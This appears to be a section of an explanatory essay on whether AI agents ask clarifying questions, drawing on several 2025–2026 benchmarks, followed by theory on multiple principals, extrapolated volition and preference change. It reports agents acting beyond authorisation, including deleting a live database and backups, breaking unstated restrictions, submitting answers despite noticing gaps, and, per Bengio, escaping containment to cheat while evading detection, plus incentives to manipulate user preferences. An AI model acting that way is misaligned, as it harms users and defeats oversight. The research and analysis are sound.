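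## Do current AI agents ask when an instruction is unclear?

In theory, an agent that is unsure what a person wants should ask whenever the mistakes it could avoid by asking matter more than the interruption. Today's agents are mostly language models with tools, and their developers didn't build them to play assistance games. Researchers can test whether these agents ask anyway by removing information from a task and letting a simulated user supply it on request.

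An agent that goes ahead without asking may have misread the request, for instance by treating it as certain that the office worker doesn't need the old folders. Or it may have recognised that it could be wrong and gone ahead anyway. Better inference of intentions would help only in the first case.

### Agents that can ask but often don't

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten 500 real reports of software problems, removing much of the detail. Agents had to fix each problem from the full report, the short one, or the short one plus answers from a simulated user who had the full report. The agents almost never asked questions unprompted, so the researchers required them to ask in the last condition. The answers increased the share of problems fixed by up to 74% over the short report alone. With the answers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached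 89% of its performance on full reports, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In a separate test, agents randomly received either a full or a short report and could choose whether to ask questions. The instructions varied in how strongly they encouraged asking.

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Failed to ask about a short report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
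| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, which is no better than ignoring the report and always asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked more needless questions but missed far fewer useful ones, which can be a good trade. Over 100 short and 100 full reports, moderate encouragement would add 72 useful questions and 24 needless ones. If each question loses one unit, as with the shared drive, they lose 96 units in total, while a single wrong deletion loses 104 units compared with compressing the folders.

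Later models ask more, but how often depends heavily on the task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from office, coding and tool-use tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its own and never on the coding tasks. Asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on the tool-use tasks from 47% to 78%, below the 100% it achieved with complete instructions.

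The newest models do fairly well when finding out what someone needs is part of the job. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested whether agents could discover a customer's unstated requirements for database queries. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol 75.2%, while open-weight models recovered between 41.8% and 49.4%. Claude models uncovered 71.4% of a set of hidden facts when the customer's opening request was vaguest, but 53.6% when it was most detailed. A long, careful message that leaves out the contract may therefore be more dangerous than "free up space on the shared drive", because the agent has less reason to look for gaps.

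### Do agents ask more when a mistake would be worse?

Some of the tasks in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closely resemble the shared-drive example, such as deleting old branches of code or expired files. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, varying how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared or live systems. The agents could act without anyone's confirmation.

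The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the possible damage made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread.

An agent that chose by expected value would behave differently. Suppose the office agent gives a probability of 0.995 to D, the hypothesis that it is allowed to delete the folders. If a wrong deletion is worth −100 units, deleting has an expected value of 9.45 and asking 8.97, so the agent should delete. If a wrong deletion is worth −1,000 units, the expected value of deleting falls to 4.95, and the agent should ask, even though it is just as sure of what the worker wants.

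Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. A dangerous operation doesn't point to any particular missing fact. The instruction itself mentioned the shared or live system, so the agents probably didn't overlook the danger, but they may have failed to work out what it implied.

Across five combinations of model and software, the agents asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases. Most of the models were small, so the strongest models may do better. The software also mattered, since the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but in only 10.5% inside another tool, OpenCode. The model presumably understood the instructions about equally well in both, so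 much of the difference must come from what it did when it was unsure. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask.

Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts in the first case and 124 in the second. The answers improved its average progress by 25.6 and 16.7 percentage points respectively, so each question helped more on average when it asked fewer. This matches the theory, but the second message also told the agent to interrupt only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong, so it may have been following that rule more than weighing the benefit of asking against the disruption.

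Agents tend to stop when an instruction leaves out the goal, but not when it leaves out a restriction. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and tested five recent models in four software tools. Without a stated goal, the agents completed 13.8% of tasks. Without the restrictions, they completed 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions, and broke a restriction every time. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would raise success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the restrictions were missing. Nobody answered the questions in the tests, and the estimates assume that an answer would restore all the missing information.

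The signed contract on the shared drive is an example of this kind of missing restriction, since the agent can free the space without getting stuck. But the agents in AM-Bench did not always misread the user. A careful agent could guess that it shouldn't open a file of stored passwords, though it could learn some office rules only by asking.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tried to separate failures to notice a gap from failures to act on it. They took 300 coding and database tasks and introduced three to five problems into each, such as a missing value or two requirements that contradict each other. Many became apparent only after the agent had started work. Models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves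 when to ask.

This drop probably makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was. An agent had to resolve every problem in a task to pass, so it could ask most of the right questions and still usually fail. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the problems. If a task had four problems and it found each with that probability, independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39% of tasks, compared with 91% when it had full information.

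On the database tasks, 76–88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from applying a false belief. These models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so better inference might help them. Claude often noticed. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of the user's intention would not correct this behaviour. This evidence is limited because a language model classified the failures, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its choice.

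Earlier work with probes likewise found that models represent a sender's intent more reliably than they act on it. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests whether models respond suitably when someone's preferences don't settle what to do, found a milder gap of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often chose the right kind of response but left out something necessary, for instance by asking a question that was too vague. Astra could usually produce a complete response when the instructions spelled out what it had to contain, which raised the share that passed the checks from 50.8% to 94.4%.

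Agents can also ask and still get the task wrong. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. A language model played 44 users, who put 74 tasks into their own words and answered the agents' questions. Average task completion across nine models was 69% with the original instructions and 44% with the simulated users. In about 60% of the cases where an agent lost points, it had tried to do what the user mentioned but got some of it wrong. In only 17% of them did the agent lose points solely because of things the user never mentioned.

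The same researchers tried two remedies on GPT-6 Astra, and neither recovered the loss. One was to show it a profile of the user. The other was to require at least one question before it acted, and completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out. These results suggest that neither more questions nor more information about the user is enough by itself. They don't establish whether the agents misunderstood what users told them or understood it and made mistakes in a long series of actions.

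In another 11% of cases, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review first, and the scoring counted this as a failure. Training agents on such scores would teach them not to defer to users.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents understood what a client wanted separately from how well they built it. It adapted 100 real software commissions, each worth at least $4,000. Agents questioned a simulated client before starting work. One copy of the agent then built the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, but its software passed every test on only 67% of projects.

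Misunderstanding what clients wanted could by itself account for Astra's failures, even if Astra could build everything it understood correctly. Each project had about five questions, and an agent that got each one right 87.5% of the time, independently, would get all five right on only 51% of projects. To find out whether misunderstanding does explain the failures, researchers would need to check whether the software fails on the same requirements that the agent misunderstood.

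### Training agents to ask

Prompting was not enough in the experiments of Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. Models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps a separate, unchanging model to predict the correct answer:

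gain = log P(answer | query, reply) − log P(answer | query).

Suppose the correct answer is to keep the folders, and the reply raises the model's probability for that answer from 0.2 to 0.95. With natural logarithms, the gain is ln(0.95 / 0.2) = 1.56. A question gets no reward if the reply leaves that probability unchanged, so the model can't earn reward just by asking questions.

Trinh and colleagues used a simpler method to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap in the instructions and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, plus a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. It got better at asking questions and completed more tasks. Training on coding tasks also improved its questions on database tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that what it learned was not specific to one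 kind of task.

Counting only the reward for each question, asking raises the expected reward if the chance that the question addresses a real gap is above 25%. At 25%, the expected gain (0.25 × 0.3) equals the expected penalty (0.75 × 0.1). That threshold is the same whether the gap concerns a file name or the only copy of a contract. An agent trained this way could ask questions about real gaps and still ignore the stakes, as the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests did.

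Other methods give more weight to how useful an answer would be. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and bases its training on the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools. An agent in an assistance game would behave similarly, although an agent that measures only its uncertainty could still ask about differences that hardly matter.

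Training of this kind is easiest when developers know the right answer and can simulate a user who provides it, but real users are less helpful. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that models clarified software requirements much better when simulated users gave explicit, detailed replies than when they answered vaguely or changed their minds. Some real users may also approve an agent's requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, though many of those requests were no doubt reasonable.

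### Agents that go beyond what people authorised

Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provided a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent working in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. The user meant the work to stay in the test environment, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. A better model of the user's intention might have prevented this, because hardly anyone who asks for work in a test environment wants the live database deleted. Asking the user might also have prevented it, as might software that blocked the deletion whatever the agent inferred.

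Misreading is a much less convincing explanation for some other incidents in 2026. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. He hypothesises that after training, agents keep behaving as if they were pursuing whatever training rewarded, including the approval of the people who rated their outputs. He thinks such behaviour could become more severe as agents become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

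An agent that hides its actions behaves as though it already predicts that people would object to them. A more accurate model of those people wouldn't give it a reason to stop, and could make it better at hiding.

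## Whose intentions count, and at what time?

Even if the office agent knew exactly what everyone in the office wanted, it would still need a rule for resolving conflicts between people, and another for when one person wants different things at different times. Neither rule follows from the posterior, however accurate it is.

### Two people and one drive

The worker shares the drive with a records officer, who has to find old documents on request. Suppose somebody has moved the signed contract somewhere safe, so the stakes are ordinary, and the agent knows both people's payoffs.

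| Action | Worker | Records officer | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old folders | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Compress old folders | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that acts for several people, each with a private reward. The designers have to choose a *social welfare function*, which combines these rewards into one. The agent deletes the folders if the function adds the rewards, but compresses them if the function takes the lowest reward. More evidence about the worker or the officer can't help the designers choose, because the agent already knows what both of them want.

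Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's payoffs add up to the same total. If that total is 1, the worker's payoffs become 0.71 for deleting and 0.29 for compressing, while the officer's become 0 and 1. Compressing now has the higher sum, 1.29 against 0.71. Comparing hypotheses about one person also required a common unit, but only one of those hypotheses could be true, whereas here both people exist and have a claim on the agent.

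Fickinger and colleagues show that an agent that is unsure about the rewards can maximise expected welfare over its posterior. Under the lowest-payoff rule, though, it has to find the lowest payoff in each possible case before averaging across cases. Suppose deletion is equally likely to be worth 10 to the worker and −10 to the officer, or the reverse. Each person's average is 0, which makes deletion look harmless, but somebody always loses 10. The agent therefore needs to know how the two people's wishes are correlated, which separate posteriors don't show.

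### Reasons to exaggerate

In a game with one person, that person gains by teaching the robot well. With several people, the robot pursues their combined reward while each person pursues their own.

Suppose the worker and the officer each clear out a test folder to show the agent how much to delete, and the agent copies the average. If both showed what they actually wanted, the worker would delete 80% of the files and the officer 40%, so the agent would delete 60%. But the officer can bring the average down to 40% by deleting nothing. The worker's best response is to delete everything, and the agent ends up deleting 50%. The agent then learns little beyond which of them wants more deleted.

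In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people could work out such misleading demonstrations quickly for a widely used family of learning methods. So designers can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

An agent could try to correct for exaggeration, but a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 limits what any correction can achieve. A procedure is *straightforward* if everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Gibbard showed that a straightforward procedure without randomness must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. If the agent can only delete or compress, the worker and the officer have no reason to vote dishonestly. Once it can also move folders to an archive, no procedure that gives both of them a say can guarantee that they never have a reason to. The theorem implies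 that there will be situations in which someone benefits from lying, but not that people will lie often.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid this problem when demonstrations have real consequences for the people who give them. For example, an officer who deletes nothing from their own working drive is left with a full one. Let w be the weight people give to these direct consequences compared with what the robot does later. If someone makes a single choice and payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, a misleading choice loses them at least w and gains them at most M, so honesty is best whenever w is greater than M. Smaller weights also help. In a vote between three options by three people, raising w from 0 to 1 reduces the share of possible preferences that allows manipulation from a third to a ninth.

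The drawback is that people have to do much of the work themselves. If the agent watches the officer handle ten folders and then processes forty thousand on its own, the outcomes of those ten hardly matter to the officer, who loses almost nothing by exaggerating.

The company that deploys an agent can want something different from what its users want. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, but a group of pranksters wanted offensive entertainment and got it to make racist comments in less than a day. A better model of what those users intended wouldn't have helped Microsoft.

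### The present request or the considered wish

A single person can also want several things at once. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences form layers, with different time horizons and levels of abstraction, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. The worker may want space today and generally prefer to keep old work, but would decide after a month's thought that the office hoards too much. A perfect predictor could give all three statements a probability of 1, and that would not determine which one the agent should act on.

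Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A hasn't really helped him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He then extends the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were.

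His proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), is that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want under these conditions, then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the result is too unpredictable or self-contradictory, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

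The case for relying on what people would want on reflection is strongest when an AI's decisions would be hard to reverse. People now find some practices horrifying that earlier generations thought normal, and later generations may be horrified by some of ours. Yudkowsky also argues that the programmers deserve no more say than anyone else. A fixed list of moral principles provides no way to correct mistakes in it, whereas under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) the system would replace itself or shut down if people would on reflection reject it.

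Paul Christiano proposed a more exact definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains that the procedure defines a mathematical model of one person's brain and an environment in which it could spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever this imagined person finally writes down. That answer is defined even if nobody can calculate it, like the number of primes below some enormous number, and the AI would have to estimate it.

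Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the definition presents ethical choices as technical ones. The designers have to decide whose brain to model, how long it thinks and whether it ever feels hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but the capacity for it may also be part of why they care about others who are hungry. If the modeled brain's conclusions depend heavily on such details, the designers have chosen much of the outcome.

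The most modest option is for the agent to serve the worker's present request, interpreted using facts the worker would accept at once. Yudkowsky also gives a good argument for this. He measures the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He thinks that someone helping a friend in everyday life shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering for others' own good.

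The office agent can also test its inference when the distance is short. It can tell the worker that a folder holds the only copy of a contract and ask whether that changes the request. It has no comparable way to test what the worker would want after centuries of reflection, and no record of human behaviour includes anyone who has reflected for that long. A posterior over such wishes would depend almost entirely on its prior and on the definition of reflection.

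The modest reading has a drawback when the request itself is terrible. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that a genie helps Fred if it explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it when he insists. As a compromise, he suggests in the same essay giving distant extrapolations of what people would want more power to stop an action than to start one, although he came to doubt that such rules belonged in the AI's initial design. An office agent could likewise pause if it predicted that the worker would later regret a deletion, but wait for actual agreement before doing anything the worker hadn't asked for.

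### Preferences that the agent can change

People also change their minds, and an agent can cause this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such changes by making a person's reward function depend on their *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change that state. This differs from steering the evidence, because the worker actually wants something different afterwards, and an accurate model would predict the new wish.

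Suppose the agent clears old folders every week for four weeks. The first deletion upsets the worker, who values it at −10. The worker then stops relying on the drive for old work and values every later deletion at 10. Compression is worth 4 throughout.

| Whose judgement counts | Delete every week | Compress every week | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker at the start | −40 | 16 | compress |
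| The worker as they are each week | −10 + 30 = 20 | 16 | delete |
| The worker at the end | 40 | 16 | delete |

An agent with a fixed objective computed from old records roughly serves the worker's original preferences. This seems safest, but it can keep people from changing their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot has learned his current preferences. If he approves of his unhealthy habits of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would later have questioned them.

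Serving a person's original preference can also mean making a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

If the agent judges each week by the worker's preferences in that week, it has a reason to make the worker easier to please. Over three weeks, deleting scores 10 and not deleting scores 12, but over four weeks deleting scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people who have two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after the person changes state is higher than the best available without the change, an agent that plans far enough ahead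 will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

Making the agent plan less far ahead would remove this incentive, but the agent would then miss other harms that appear later. Clickbait attracts attention immediately and erodes trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps recommending it.

One reason to judge everything by the worker's final preferences is that people often understand their choices better in hindsight. But this gives the original objection no weight. The agent would delete even if it had only one week, because the worker would afterwards value that deletion at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training on human approval, in which people judge an answer after reading it.

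They examine eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI, which gives up much of the value of a good teacher or therapist. Another accepts a plan only if every possible version of the person does at least as well as they would if the AI did nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, this rule forbids deleting and allows compressing when the plan covers a single week. If the agent could only delete or do nothing, it would have to do nothing. Over four weeks, the rule would accept one deletion and three compressions, because the original worker still comes out ahead by 2.

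The mathematics doesn't show which changes are legitimate. The worker in the table may have learned to let go of useless clutter, or may have given up hope of protecting their files. Both explanations fit the same payoffs, yet most people would welcome one change and object to the other. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows every reward function and how its actions would alter them, so better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty. Their examples are deliberately simple and don't measure how often real systems change people in this way. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

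### When there may be no single reward to infer

So far, we have assumed that each person at each time has a definite payoff for every outcome. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people don't always have one. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country in which they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Because freedom and security have no common scale, they may have the kind of incomplete preferences that Thornley proposed for agents. The paper cites experiments suggesting that people do have such gaps in their preferences. A reward function can't represent these gaps because it has to give each option a number.

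Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this point to criticize assistance games. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If he was right, Spizzirri argues, the "true utility function" that the agent in an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist. The usual models can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. In the shared-drive example, the probabilities of D (the agent may delete old folders) and K (it must keep them) would still add up to 1 even if neither were true of the worker.

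One reply is that the agent could score tidiness and ease of audit separately and discard only the options that do worse than another option on both. Spizzirri accepts that this represents values better, but objects that the agent must eventually pick one of the remaining options. It then has to weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision isn't practical at scale. This is a serious problem for a system that moderates millions of posts, but less serious for an office agent that finds three hard cases in a month and can take them to the worker. People also have to act when their values conflict, so the need to choose doesn't by itself count against the agent.

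Another reply is to infer people's *meta-preferences*, their views about how to settle such conflicts. Spizzirri answers that these are values too and can conflict in the same way. He is more sympathetic to updating the objective continually, but thinks current methods only replace one fixed target with a newer one. He worries that an AI system can change what the terms in its objective mean. For example, developers may define consent as explicit approval and then deploy an assistant that builds so much trust that users approve things they would otherwise have refused.

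But Spizzirri concedes that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a bounded task and outside monitoring. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly limits reward learning to narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Clearing temporary files for Friday's video upload fits these limits, but deciding which records of its past the office should keep does not, even though the same agent could do both with the same commands.

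For AI systems with a broader role, the paper proposes *normative standards* negotiated by the people affected and suited to the role, such as the standards of a good assistant. The office might agree that the records officer decides which folders it must keep, that the worker decides about the rest, and that nobody may delete a file under a legal hold. The agent would then infer the worker's intentions only within those limits. It wouldn't have to weigh 10 units for the worker against 4 for the officer, because the agreement would determine who decides.

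Someone still has to write the rule, and the worker and the officer may exaggerate when they negotiate it, as they did in their demonstrations. But they can argue about it openly before the agent acts, and change it when the office changes. If the wording is ambiguous, the agent can refuse any action that would break the rule under a plausible reading. The agent might still influence what the worker wants, but persuading the worker wouldn't release a folder that the officer had decided to keep.
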